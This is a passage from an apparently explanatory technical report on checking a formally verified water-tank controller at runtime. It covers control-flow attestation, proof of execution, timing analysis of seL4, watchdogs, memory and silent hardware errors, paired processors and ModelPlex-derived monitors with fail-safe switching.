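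*Control-flow attestation* gives the appraiser a record of the path the program took. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026), in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing*, describe the usual procedure. A root of trust on the device logs the program's jumps, calls and returns, then authenticates the log together with the program memory and the appraiser's challenge. The appraiser follows the log through the approved program and looks for a step the program doesn't allow. It must also check the code, because the logged addresses mean little if the instructions there have changed. *HPCCFA* (2026) contrasts this method with *control-flow integrity*, which prevents some control-flow attacks but doesn't let the appraiser confirm the path.

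The logs can become very large. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) cites an earlier system that produced 257,756 bytes for a 38-second run. ENOLA's own report grows with the number of *basic blocks* in the program (stretches of code without a jump) rather than with the length of the run. It combines a record of which blocks occurred with two running hashes, one for returns and one for other jumps. On a set of benchmark programs it averaged 397 bytes, against 21,009 for the earlier system. However, the appraiser has to find a path that fits the hashes, and in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Real programs rarely come close to the worst case, and a controller as simple as the tank's should be easy to check.

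A compromised device may also refuse to send its log. The appraiser can then infer that something is wrong, but it can't find the fault that let the attacker in. In *control-flow auditing*, the root of trust sends the log itself, which guarantees delivery unless the network is blocked forever. In an earlier design, ACFA, the program had to wait until the appraiser had acknowledged each part of the log, which made four small applications, including a medical syringe pump, run 48.9 to 70.9 per cent longer.

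The newer design by Lengert and colleagues, CARAMEL, divides the log into two halves. The program keeps running and fills one half while the root of trust sends the other through its own communication circuit. The increase in running time fell to between 24.8 and 41.3 per cent with a 2-kilobyte log, and to between 15.5 and 22.6 per cent with 4 kilobytes. All these figures use control-flow attestation without guaranteed delivery as the baseline, so they understate the slowdown relative to an unprotected program. CARAMEL also needs 4.5 per cent more logic and 17.2 per cent more registers than the unmodified processor. *RunPBA* (2025) points out that custom circuits like these are expensive to adopt. RunPBA and ENOLA instead use security features that some processors already have.

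The tank's operators would need to plan for a network failure. If both halves of CARAMEL's log are full and the appraiser doesn't answer, the root of trust stops the program. If the wait lasts longer than ε, this security measure for assumption 3 breaks assumption 4, that the controller wakes on time. The valve therefore has to close by itself when commands stop arriving.

### Proving that a command came from the approved rule

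The valve's computer could also request evidence about each command it receives. *Proof of execution* links an output to a run of a particular function. The appraiser names the function and sends a challenge. The root of trust hashes the function's code, lets it run from its first instruction to its last, and signs the hash, the output and the challenge together. A program that issues a valve command without running the function can't produce this signature.

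Earlier systems suspended all other software during the run so that nothing could interfere. That is impractical for a controller that must also respond to timers and alarms. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, present a system called PEARTS that allows interruptions and records them. Its signature is:

σ = Sign(H(F) ‖ challenge ‖ E ‖ T ‖ output)

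F is the function's code. E lists any interference by other software with the memory or devices that F was using, and T lists when each interruption began and ended. If other software tries to use one of these resources, PEARTS logs the attempt and then allows it. The appraiser therefore has to examine E before accepting the output, and can also use T to check whether an interruption delayed the controller by more than the proof allows.

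Joia Neto and colleagues ran PEARTS alongside an unmodified real-time operating system, FreeRTOS. A single task took 10.6 to 19.8 per cent longer, and the slowdown grew roughly in proportion to the number of other tasks. The reports were short, between 84 and 244 bytes.

A command can still be wrong in two ways even when its proof of execution is valid. First, the proof protects a sensor reading only once it is digital, so a sensor that reads 0.5 too low still leads to a valid signature. Second, the proof doesn't record each jump inside the function. If a malformed reading could exploit a memory error in F and make it skip the comparison, only control-flow attestation would show the wrong path.

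### Data that acts as instructions

Some attacks change neither the code nor the path. Suppose the controller keeps the tank's capacity m in data memory, and a network message can change it from 10 to 12. When the level is 7, the controller reads it, calculates a limit of 5, makes the comparison and sets the valve, executing the same instructions in the same order as before. The code's hash, the LMT and the log of jumps are all correct. If the message arrived before the function started, the proof of execution is valid too, because the approved function did calculate 5. Armanuzzaman and colleagues place such data-only attacks outside their threat model.

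Input can have even more influence if a program interprets it as commands. Bratus and colleagues note that their memory protection doesn't stop *command injection*, in which a program passes an attacker's text to a more privileged program that executes it. At the tank, an operator's comment might contain a database command that deletes the controller's records when the logging program stores the comment. If the controller ran filling schedules written as scripts, its measurement would identify the interpreter but not the next script. A language model is an extreme case, because its prompt largely determines what it does, but changing the prompt doesn't change the hash of its weights.

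Measuring data helps if the data has one correct value. Bratus and colleagues suggest that programmers use a separate part of memory for values that stay constant after start-up, and seal it so that any later write triggers an interrupt. The tank's m and ε could go there. This doesn't work for a level reading or an operator's message, because these are supposed to vary and so have no reference value.

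The artifact's own proof can cover input that varies. If the theorem states that the level stays between 0 and 10 for every sequence of messages, it covers hostile messages as well as ordinary ones. With a proof about the actual binary, the same theorem also rules out overflows caused by a message that overwrites a return address, since any such message would be a counterexample. Four conditions determine whether the proof covers an attack through the input:

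- **The theorem allows every message that can arrive.** If it assumes that messages are well formed, an attacker can send a malformed one. Another program then has to reject such messages before they reach the controller, and that program needs its own proof.
- **The proof covers the program's use of memory.** A proof about the formula f ≤ (m − x)/ε doesn't exclude a memory error in the C code that implements it.
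- **The proof includes every program that interprets the message on its way to the valve.** If the controller passes text to an unproved command interpreter, the theorem doesn't limit what happens next.
- **The specification limits the effect on the tank.** A proof that an interpreter executes every script correctly also applies to a script that opens the valve and leaves it open.

The last two conditions are easier to meet if a small proved program checks each flow immediately before it reaches the valve, as in Moon and Varshney's containment theorem. The scripts and messages before the check could then contain anything without causing an overflow. But the check needs the true m and a reliable level reading, so it can't take either from those messages.

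For the tank, this means assumption 3 is too narrow. The check's copy of m and its stored return addresses are in data memory, where a faulty network card could overwrite them without changing any code. The proof doesn't cover such a write, because its environment model contains only the program's own actions, and RATA wouldn't record it, because its circuit monitors only program memory. The assumption should be that nothing outside the proved program alters its code or data.

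## Checks on timing, faults and operating conditions

Assumptions 4 and 5 about the tank are that the controller wakes on time and that the processor computes correctly. Either can fail even when the approved code in memory is unaltered, so a matching hash is not evidence that either holds.

The valve stays at its last setting until the next command arrives, so a late command can let the level pass the limit of 10. Suppose the level is 8 and the controller sets an inflow of 2, the most its rule allows. If the controller next runs after 1 second, the level will be 8 + 2 × 1 = 10, but after 1.5 seconds it will be 8 + 2 × 1.5 = 11. Proving the rule for ε = 1.5 would allow for that delay, but would limit the inflow at this level to 1.33. Someone would still have to show that the controller never takes longer than 1.5 seconds.

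### Calculating the longest delay

The *worst-case execution time* of a piece of code is the longest it can take on a given processor. Tests can't establish it, because the slowest combination of inputs and hardware state may never come up. Engineers therefore calculate an upper bound. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, did this for the seL4 kernel, starting from the binary because the compiler changes the code:

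1. They extracted a control-flow graph, which records which blocks of instructions can follow which.
2. They found the most times each loop can repeat. For example, if a register starts at 0 and grows by 4 on every pass until it reaches 256, the loop runs 64 times. An automatic solver proved such limits, often using facts already established about the C code.
3. A model of the processor gave each block b a maximum cost c_b in clock cycles. An optimisation program then looked for the most expensive path, where n_b is the number of times block b runs:

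   bound = max Σ c_b n_b

4. They checked whether the program could really follow that path. If two branches on it required contradictory conditions, they excluded the combination and repeated the third step.

In the kernel's static configuration, where programs can't create or delete kernel objects after start-up, the last step cut the bound from 1,193,000 cycles to 532,000, or 1 millisecond on a 532-megahertz processor. In the general configuration, the bound was about 6.3 million cycles, or 12 milliseconds.

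The bound depends on how the hardware handles caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The processor's first-level caches replace entries almost at random, so Sewell and colleagues counted on only a quarter of each cache's capacity. They switched off the second-level cache because, in their calculation, its worst-case delay outweighed its benefit. If an operator switches it back on, the conditions of the analysis no longer hold, so this setting belongs on the appraiser's list.

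Timers and devices signal the processor through interrupts. The kernel disables interrupts while it works, so the timer interrupt that wakes the tank's controller may be delayed. Long operations contain *preemption points*, where the kernel can stop to handle a waiting interrupt, but three slow operations in the verified kernel lacked them. The analysis treated those three as though they had them. The static configuration forbids these operations, so its bound is safer to use.

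For the tank, 12 milliseconds is a small part of ε. If the timer wakes the controller every 0.9 seconds, all delays together may reach 0.1 seconds. However, the kernel's bound covers only the kernel, so the controller's own calculation and any program with higher priority need bounds as well.

These figures no longer apply to current versions of seL4. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) explain that the old analysis tool was no longer maintained and that Arm stopped publishing instruction timings for a period. They conclude that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees". Their new analysis can process the whole kernel on a 64-bit RISC-V processor. It uses the real-time variant, whose correctness proof the seL4 project completed in June 2026, according to the news item they cite. But its current result of 21 million cycles is based on invented timings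 and a limit of ten repetitions for every loop. They expect proved timings in early 2027.

Measurements can show why sharing hardware makes such bounds hard to obtain. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) reports that an seL4-based virtual machine took an average of about 9 microseconds to respond to an interrupt when it ran alone, and 86 when other virtual machines competed with it. Both averages are tiny compared with ε, but the proof requires a maximum.

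### Watchdogs and deadline monitors

Without an up-to-date timing bound, the tank's operators need a way to limit the harm from a late decision. A *watchdog timer* is a counter, usually a separate circuit, that triggers a fixed action if the program doesn't restart it before it runs out. On many computers the action is a reboot, but the tank's valve might stay open during a reboot, so the watchdog should close the valve directly.

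The timeout must allow for the time the valve takes to close. Suppose the valve takes 0.2 seconds and, in the worst case, lets the full inflow through until it is shut. With a timeout of 1 second, the level in the example can reach 8 + 2 × 1.2 = 10.4. A timeout of 0.8 seconds limits it to 10, but the controller must then make a decision at least every 0.8 seconds.

The controller should restart the count only after reading the sensor, calculating a flow and sending the command, because a background routine might keep restarting it after the control rule has stopped. Even then, a controller that commands an inflow of 7 every half second would still not trigger the watchdog. A *windowed watchdog* also acts if the restart comes too early, which catches a program stuck in a short loop around the restart instruction.

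A *deadline monitor* measures when each task starts and finishes. If a decision that used to take 5 milliseconds now takes 300, the monitor can warn the operators well before the watchdog would act. Some monitors can also stop an overrunning task. *Enabling Deterministic User-Level Interrupts in Real-Time Processors via Hardware Extension* (2026) evaluates processor hardware intended to terminate interrupt-handling code that breaks its time limits. A deadline monitor written as an ordinary program is weaker, because whatever delays the controller may delay the monitor too.

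Both devices need a clock independent of the system they monitor. If the computer's clock slows to half speed, the controller's one-second wait lasts two seconds. An inflow of 2 would then raise the tank from level 8 to 12. A watchdog driven by the same clock would also run at half speed and detect no delay. A watchdog with its own oscillator and power supply would close the valve on time. A failed watchdog gives no warning, so the operators should let it expire on purpose at each start-up and confirm that the valve closes.

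With this arrangement, the tank stays safe when the controller doesn't wake on time, as long as the watchdog and valve work. Both are much simpler to test than the controller's timing.

### Errors in memory

seL4's proof takes correct hardware as given, and so does the tank's. The available checks cover different faults:

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | A few flipped bits in a stored word | Wrong results calculated before storage; larger groups of flips |
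| Self-test | Defects that the test happens to trigger | Defects that need other data or instructions |
| Paired processors | Most faults in one of the two | Faults or wrong inputs that affect both alike |
| Temperature and voltage sensors | Operation outside the rated range | Defects that cause errors within the range |

Error-correcting (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with each word. A small version, the Hamming code, adds three check bits to four bits of data. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of the seven, and each is set so that its group has an even number of ones. The groups are positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

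An inflow of 3 is 0011 in binary, which this code stores as 1000011. If position 5 flips, the data bits become 0111, which is 7. Groups 1 and 4 now each contain an odd number of ones. Adding the group numbers gives 5, the position of the error, so the memory can flip that bit back and return 3.

This small code can't correct two errors. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 fail, the memory wrongly flips position 3, and the controller reads an inflow of 13. An eighth bit that keeps the total number of ones even lets the memory detect and report two flips, though not correct them, because the total stays even while some groups fail. Three flips may still look like one. Server memory applies the same idea to longer words.

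ECC can't help if the processor calculates 7 instead of 3, since the memory will store 7 with the correct check bits for 7.

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. It matters for a proof of isolation because one program could change another's data without permission to write to it. On the tank's computer, even the logging program could in principle alter m.

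Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer in 2014, and the current generation of memory, DDR5, resists it better than DDR4 did. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found considerably fewer gaps in DDR5's built-in protection but could still cause errors. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that they tested 15 SK Hynix modules made between 2021 and 2024, all on one AMD platform, and that error correction didn't prevent the attack. The correction built into DDR5 chips didn't prevent it either, according to the researchers' statement in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). This sample from one manufacturer can't establish a vulnerability rate for DDR5 as a whole. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls it an open question how well current protections withstand sophisticated attackers.

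The latest DDR5 specification adds a counter to each row so that the memory can request protective refreshes when a row has been accessed too many times. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) warns that the specification leaves much of the design to manufacturers and that security depends heavily on their choices. Intel's *Rowhammer* notes that attackers have got past protections that once appeared effective. The operators would do better to give the controller memory that it doesn't share with less trusted programs than to rely on a module's label.

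### Silent data corruption

A *silent data corruption* is a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal. Operators of large data centres have found it more common than chip makers' targets suggest. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's fleet are defective despite passing the manufacturer's tests, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 of every million chips corrupt data silently.

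The silent rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because their tests can't find every defective chip. Among processors already known to be defective on two of the platforms, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Meta (2025) also reports roughly one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical one per million for *soft errors*, the temporary bit flips caused by radiation and similar disturbances.

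If the tank's computer used such a chip, the chance of this kind of defect would be about one in a thousand. A simple industrial processor may be more reliable, but the fleet studies don't cover those. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, published a post calling measurement of the silent error rate "a contradiction in terms". The figures count only errors that were eventually detected.

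The companies also disagree about when the defects arise. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing flaws, some of which cause errors only after early use, and don't expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, attributes the errors to cumulative wear. A quarter of the cases appeared in testing before deployment and 40 per cent around a year after deployment. The sample is small and GPUs may age differently from CPUs, but under either explanation one test at installation isn't enough.

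### Self-tests

A self-test runs a calculation with a known answer and checks the result. It can miss a defect that appears only with particular data, after particular instructions, or at a particular voltage or temperature. Zheng and colleagues found that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective GPUs. When they replayed the work that had raised an alarm, one GPU could fail every time and another only once in a hundred million runs.

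Google had a similar experience on one server platform, where a few days of testing before deployment found 12 per cent of the defective machines and later tests found 29 per cent. The company identified another 49 per cent from suspicious events such as crashes, and checks inside important software found the remaining 10 per cent.

Frequent short tests and occasional long ones find different defects. Meta (2022) reported that short tests run alongside normal work detected 70 per cent of its fleet's corruptions within 15 days. Only longer tests on machines taken out of service found the other 30 per cent. In 2025, Meta was running those longer tests on each machine every 45 to 60 days.

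The tank's controller is simple enough that its own program can serve as the test. While the valve is closed, operators can replay recorded sensor readings and compare every command with another computer's output for the same readings. ByteDance diagnoses its GPUs similarly, by repeating the exact production workload, and has resolved 40 incidents with this method. But a replay can't cover every temperature, voltage or future reading.

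### Repeated calculations and paired processors

A program can check its work continuously by doing each calculation twice and comparing the results. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds such checks to ordinary programs. When they simulated a processor fault that wrongly marked an input as ready, the first of two identical multiplications used 0 and the second used the correct value. If a similar fault replaced the tank's level of 8 with 0, the controller would allow an inflow of 10 instead of 2. Repeating the calculation might reveal the error.

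They then tested more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. The tool's tests detected 100 defective servers, and its added checks found 39 per cent more than the original checks on the same programs' final outputs did. A test of a single instruction could reproduce the errors of only one server.

Repeating a calculation doesn't reveal an error if the processor makes the same mistake each time. If a faulty circuit always calculates 10 − 8 as 6, both attempts agree. After computing f = (m − x)/ε, the controller can instead check that fε + x equals m. With m = 10, x = 8 and ε = 1, the faulty result f = 6 gives 6 × 1 + 8 = 14 rather than 10, which exposes the error, provided the addition and comparison are correct.

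*Paired processors* avoid relying on one set of circuits. In the usual arrangement, called lockstep, two processor cores run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a small circuit compares their outputs. If one core sends 2 and the other 6, the comparator closes the valve. The mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong, but a third core would allow a majority vote, so the system could keep working.

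Lockstep cores usually share a design and a program, and often a clock and power supply, so a design error, a voltage drop or a false sensor reading can give both cores the same wrong answer. Mitra and colleagues note that duplication also takes too much area, energy and time for ordinary data-centre chips. The overhead seems reasonable for one small controller.

### Temperature and voltage sensors

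A processor's manufacturer guarantees its behaviour only within certain ranges of temperature, voltage and clock speed. Low voltage or high temperature can slow signals inside the chip, so a circuit may store a value before the correct one arrives. Sensors compare the conditions with set limits, and the system can close the valve and stop the processor when a reading crosses a limit. The limits should allow for sensor error and the time needed to react.

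Checking sensor readings detects a failed fan or an unstable power supply. It may miss a voltage dip too short to measure or one that affects only a part of the chip far from the sensor. Normal readings are also weak evidence that a chip has no defects. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in clock frequency or thermal behaviour, and no correlation between ECC error counts and the wrong results.

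### When the faulty processor runs the check

A processor that miscalculates can also corrupt a check that runs on it. Suppose the controller wrongly chooses an inflow f of 5 at level 8, and another program on the same processor checks whether f ≤ 2. If the comparison instruction returns "true" for 5 ≤ 2, the check passes. Proving the checking program correct doesn't prevent this, because that proof also assumes correct hardware.

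The same problem can affect the appraiser and the proof checker. A random error while hashing a file will almost certainly cause a mismatch and so a false alarm. But the final decision to accept is often a single yes or no, and one wrong bit can reverse it. Running the proof checker again on a different model of processor is an easy precaution.

Physical separation makes it less likely that one fault will disable both the controller and its check. The checking processor should have its own clock, power supply and memory. If two chips each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a silent defect, both would be defective in only one pair in a million. Defects in chips from the same production batch aren't fully independent, and a design error may affect every chip of that model, so using a different chip model for the check gives better protection.

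The second processor only has to check that the flow set by the first satisfies f ≤ (m − x)/ε. It doesn't have to arrive at the same flow, so harmless rounding differences don't cause false alarms. It needs its own level sensor, because one bad reading from a shared sensor could cause both processors to err. It also needs its own connection to the valve, because the faulty controller could otherwise block the signal to close it, much as correct commands never reached the fuel pumps on the Airbus that lost two engines.

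## Monitors derived from a proof about a physical system

A second processor that checks f ≤ (m − x)/ε examines only the command. If the valve lets in more water than the controller ordered, the check still passes because the command was correct. To detect the extra water, a monitor has to compare the measured level with the level the environment model predicts. This comparison is also the main way to check the tank's sixth assumption, that sensor error and flow disturbance stay within stated bounds.

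Engineers who write such a monitor by hand might check the wrong condition. ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, derives the monitor from the same model as the safety proof. It also produces a proof that the safety proof covers any execution that passes the monitor.

### Why checking for overflow is too late

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm when the level leaves the range from 0 to 10, but by then the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a monitor can stop the program as soon as it breaks a rule and let other code handle the error. A physical system can't go back and try something else. If a car must stay at least a foot from other cars, its monitor has to check the stopping distance at the current speed, because a collision may already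 be inevitable by the time the gap shrinks to a foot.

Checking the proof's invariant, the condition that each control cycle preserves, doesn't solve this problem. For the tank, the invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, the same as the safety requirement, so it is violated only once the tank is already unsafe. It also doesn't specify how fast the water should rise, so checking it can't reveal a faulty valve.

ModelPlex instead checks whether the real system still behaves like the model. The proof covers every state the model can reach, so a system that reaches only those states is safe. The real controller can be more cautious than the model requires, for example by choosing half the permitted inflow or making decisions more often, but it must make a decision at least once every ε seconds.

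### From all runs to one run

Mitsch and Platzer write the model as a *hybrid program*, which combines ordinary commands with differential equations. One control cycle of the tank, called α, has two parts. The first is the controller's decision, which allows for a drain that can remove at most 1 unit per second:

f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

The controller picks any flow f, and a test discards the run if that flow breaks the rule. The second part describes the water until the next decision:

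t := 0; {t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}

The clock t restarts from zero. Inside the braces, the level changes at the rate f while the clock runs, as long as no more than ε seconds have passed and the level isn't negative. The notation α* means the cycle repeats any number of times.

The safety theorem for this model is:

0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [α*](0 ≤ x ≤ m)

The square brackets mean "after every run". If the tank starts in the safe range, it is still in that range after every run of the model.

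A monitor has only one real execution to examine. It knows the level x at the start of a cycle, and afterwards it knows the new level x⁺, the chosen flow f⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺. ModelPlex combines these values in another formula:

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run". Mitsch and Platzer proved that this formula is true exactly when some run of the model leads from the earlier observation to the later one. If no run does, the real system has done something that the safety proof doesn't cover.

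They also proved that if the tank starts in the safe range and every pair of successive observations passes this check, the latest observed level is safe. Each successful check shows that the model has a run from one observation to the next. These runs join end to end to form one longer run of α*, and the safety theorem covers every run of α*.

### Turning the formula into arithmetic

A controller can't evaluate the formula with angle brackets directly, because it would have to search through all possible flows and durations and solve a differential equation in every cycle. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, does this work in advance:

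1. It removes the repetition. If one pass through α explains the two observations, then α* explains them too, so the monitor can check one cycle at a time.
2. It replaces "picks any flow" with "there is a flow f", and turns the test into the condition −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. It solves the differential equation. After T seconds the level is x + fT. The formula now requires some duration T at the end of which the level is x⁺ and the clock shows t⁺. Throughout that time, the level must not be negative and the clock must not exceed ε.
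4. It substitutes the observed values for the unknown ones, so f becomes f⁺ and T becomes t⁺.
5. It removes the word "throughout". The level in the model changes in a straight line, so if it isn't negative at either end, it isn't negative in between.

Only arithmetic remains:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0

The prover can't complete this proof in advance because the formula is false for some values. The conditions it can't prove become the monitor. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the last step as finishing the proof at runtime by inserting the measured values.

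Mitsch and Platzer give two examples of mistakes this procedure prevents. Someone writing the monitor by hand might see t := 0 in the model and require t⁺ = 0, although the clock advances after that command. They might also check that the level is non-negative at the end of the cycle but forget to check it at the start.

This division of labour matters for speed because deciding whether such a formula is true for all real numbers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas evaluating it for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length.

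The monitor can also watch quantities that the model never changes. If it compares m before and after each cycle, it will detect m changing from 10 to 12 in the running controller's memory, which a check of the settings file would miss.

### The tank monitor with numbers

Suppose the level is 8 and the controller sets an inflow of 1.5 for one second, which the rule accepts because it allows up to 2. The model predicts a level of 8 + 1.5 × 1 = 9.5. If the sensor shows 9.7, the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ is false, and the monitor reports a violation even though 9.7 is within the safe range. The valve may have let in 1.7 units, the cycle may have lasted longer than the clock showed, or one of the readings may have been wrong. The monitor doesn't identify the cause, but in each case the real tank doesn't match the model.

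A reading of 9.51 would also be a violation. No real sensor is accurate enough for this monitor, so the fail-safe controller would take over almost constantly. The remedy is to add the expected errors to the model and prove safety again. In Mitsch and Platzer's extended model, the reading xₛ can differ from the true level by up to u, the true inflow can be up to d times the commanded one, and the controller's clock can lose up to c seconds per second. The controller's limit becomes:

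f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

With u = 0.2, d = 1.1 and c = 0.05, a reading of 8 allows an inflow of (10 − 8 − 0.2) × 0.95/1.1, or about 1.55. In the worst case, the true level is 8.2 and the true inflow is about 1.71. One second on the slow clock lasts 1/0.95, or about 1.053, seconds of real time. The level then reaches 8.2 + 1.71 × 1.053, which is 10.

Allowing for errors also makes the monitor less sensitive. With a commanded inflow of 1.5, the true level could rise from 8.2 to about 9.94, and the sensor could read 0.2 too high. The extended model therefore allows any reading up to about 10.14, so the monitor no longer treats the reading of 9.7 as a violation. The tank remains safe if the three error bounds are correct.

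### Checks before and after each decision

The check on successive observations is the *model monitor*. ModelPlex also derives a *controller monitor*, which checks a command before the valve acts on it, and a *prediction monitor*, which examines what could happen before the next decision. The table shows simple versions for the tank, which ignore sensor error and clock drift. In the table, δ is the largest allowed difference between the commanded and actual flow.

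| Monitor | When it runs | Condition for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of a cycle, before the controller decides | The full arithmetic formula, including x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ |
| Controller monitor | After the controller decides, before the valve moves | −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε |
| Prediction monitor | After the controller decides, before the valve moves | The controller monitor's condition and x + (f⁺ + δ)ε ≤ m |

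The prover derives the controller monitor by skipping the differential equation. This is valid because the equation can run for zero seconds, which leaves only the controller's rule to check. A model monitor could also detect an unsafe command, but only after the valve had carried it out for a whole cycle.

The prediction monitor again uses the square brackets. It passes only if every flow within δ of the commanded one keeps the level in the safe range for the next ε seconds. At level 8 with δ = 0.1, it allows an inflow of at most 1.9, whereas the controller monitor would allow 2. Because of this margin, the tank is still safe when the model monitor later finds a violation and the fail-safe controller takes over, provided the prediction monitor passed in the previous cycle and the flow stayed within δ of the command.

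Mitsch and Platzer ran the model and controller monitors in a simulation of a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a cycle of 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow, and a fail-safe command drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the level rose 1/20 of a unit per second faster than it should have under the command. The controller monitor didn't detect this because the command was correct, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the fail-safe command kept the tank within its limits. One simulated run can't establish how reliable the monitors are, but it illustrates why an operator needs both.

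### Switching to a fail-safe controller

ModelPlex intervenes much like *Simplex*, a control design from the 1990s. In Simplex, an experimental controller runs the system under supervision, and a simpler, more reliable one takes over when something goes wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex goes further by using a theorem prover to generate the monitors from the verified model and prove them correct, and by monitoring the physical part of the model as well as the controller.

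The design is attractive when nobody can verify the main controller, because only the monitors and the fail-safe controller need proofs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend it for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure how well the design works.

The tank's fail-safe controller can set the flow to zero or drain the tank. Both actions satisfy the rule at every level from 0 to 10, although in the model draining stops once the tank is empty. Many physical systems have no such simple option. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fail-safe controller must keep flying it.

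The 2018 paper contains two theorems about when switching keeps the system safe. In the theorem about bad commands, replacing a rejected command with a fail-safe one preserves the invariant because the rejected command hasn't had any physical effect yet.

The theorem about departures from the physical model shows only that the system would have remained safe if the fail-safe controller had acted at the start of the cycle in which the departure happened. The monitor doesn't detect the departure until the end of that cycle, which can be too late. Suppose the level is 8, the controller commands an inflow of 1.5, and a faulty valve lets in 3. After one second the level would be 11, so the tank overflows before the monitor has a second reading to compare.

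A prediction monitor with a bound δ of 1.5 could prevent this overflow, but it would allow an inflow of only 0.5 at level 8. Operators have to choose between filling the tank slowly and accepting that some valve faults will cause an overflow.

Both theorems also assume that the physical system follows the model once the fail-safe controller takes over. If the valve has jammed open, a command to close it does nothing. The fail-safe controller therefore needs a way to stop the water that doesn't depend on the faulty part, such as a separate valve.

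A similar problem arises when the violated assumption concerns people. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) used one description of the environment both to verify a simple cruise-control program and to monitor it afterwards. When the description allowed the driver to do anything at any time, the verification tool had to examine 949 states, which took about 20 minutes. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced this to 355 states and less than 5 minutes.

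Next, they changed the program so that it always obeyed the driver. The safety property was now false in the unrestricted environment but still true under the assumption. In a motorway simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the violated assumption as an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, but it didn't intervene. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using such reports to correct the environment model during testing, and responding to them after deployment by handing control to a person or a fail-safe system. The example also shows the risk of assumptions that make a proof easier, because the verification tool would have rejected the changed program without the assumption about the driver.

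### How large the monitors are

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for the tank and for four earlier case studies: adaptive cruise control, a speed-limit system for cars, collision avoidance for a ground robot, and the European train control system. They measured a monitor's size by counting its arithmetic, comparison and logical operators.

| System | Controller monitor, newer method | Controller monitor, older method | Model monitor, older method |
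|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | 1,111 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | Not reported |
| Speed limit | 163 | 2,452 | 19,850 |
| Train control | Not reported | 153 | Not reported |

The older method split the proof into many branches that repeated similar conditions, then used separate software to simplify the result. Nobody had verified that software, so the prover had to check the simplified monitor again. For the cruise control and the robot, this took more than 1,000 seconds. The newer method keeps the whole formula in one place and produces a proof as it goes, so it needs no second check. Its faster implementation generated each of the four controller monitors in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds.

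The improvement is less clear for model monitors. In 2016 the newer method could generate one only for the tank, because it didn't yet support the more complicated differential equations. That monitor had 58 operators, compared with 32 for the older method's. However, even the largest monitor in the table, with 19,850 operators, runs quickly. A slow processor that performs a million operations per second would evaluate it in about 20 milliseconds.

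### From a formula to a running program

The monitor is still a formula about real numbers, which a processor can store only approximately. A programmer who translates it by hand could also introduce a mistake that the proof doesn't cover. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses a chain of verified tools to turn the proved model into an executable program for ARM or x64 processors.

The program is a *sandbox* that surrounds an untrusted controller. It works as follows:

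1. It reads the initial state and checks that it satisfies the proof's starting conditions.
2. It runs the untrusted controller and receives its proposed command.
3. It applies the controller monitor to the command. If the command fails, it uses a fail-safe command instead.
4. It sends the accepted command to the motors or valves.
5. It reads the sensors again and checks whether the change fits the physical model. If the change doesn't fit, the program signals an error.
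6. It stores the new readings and returns to step 2.

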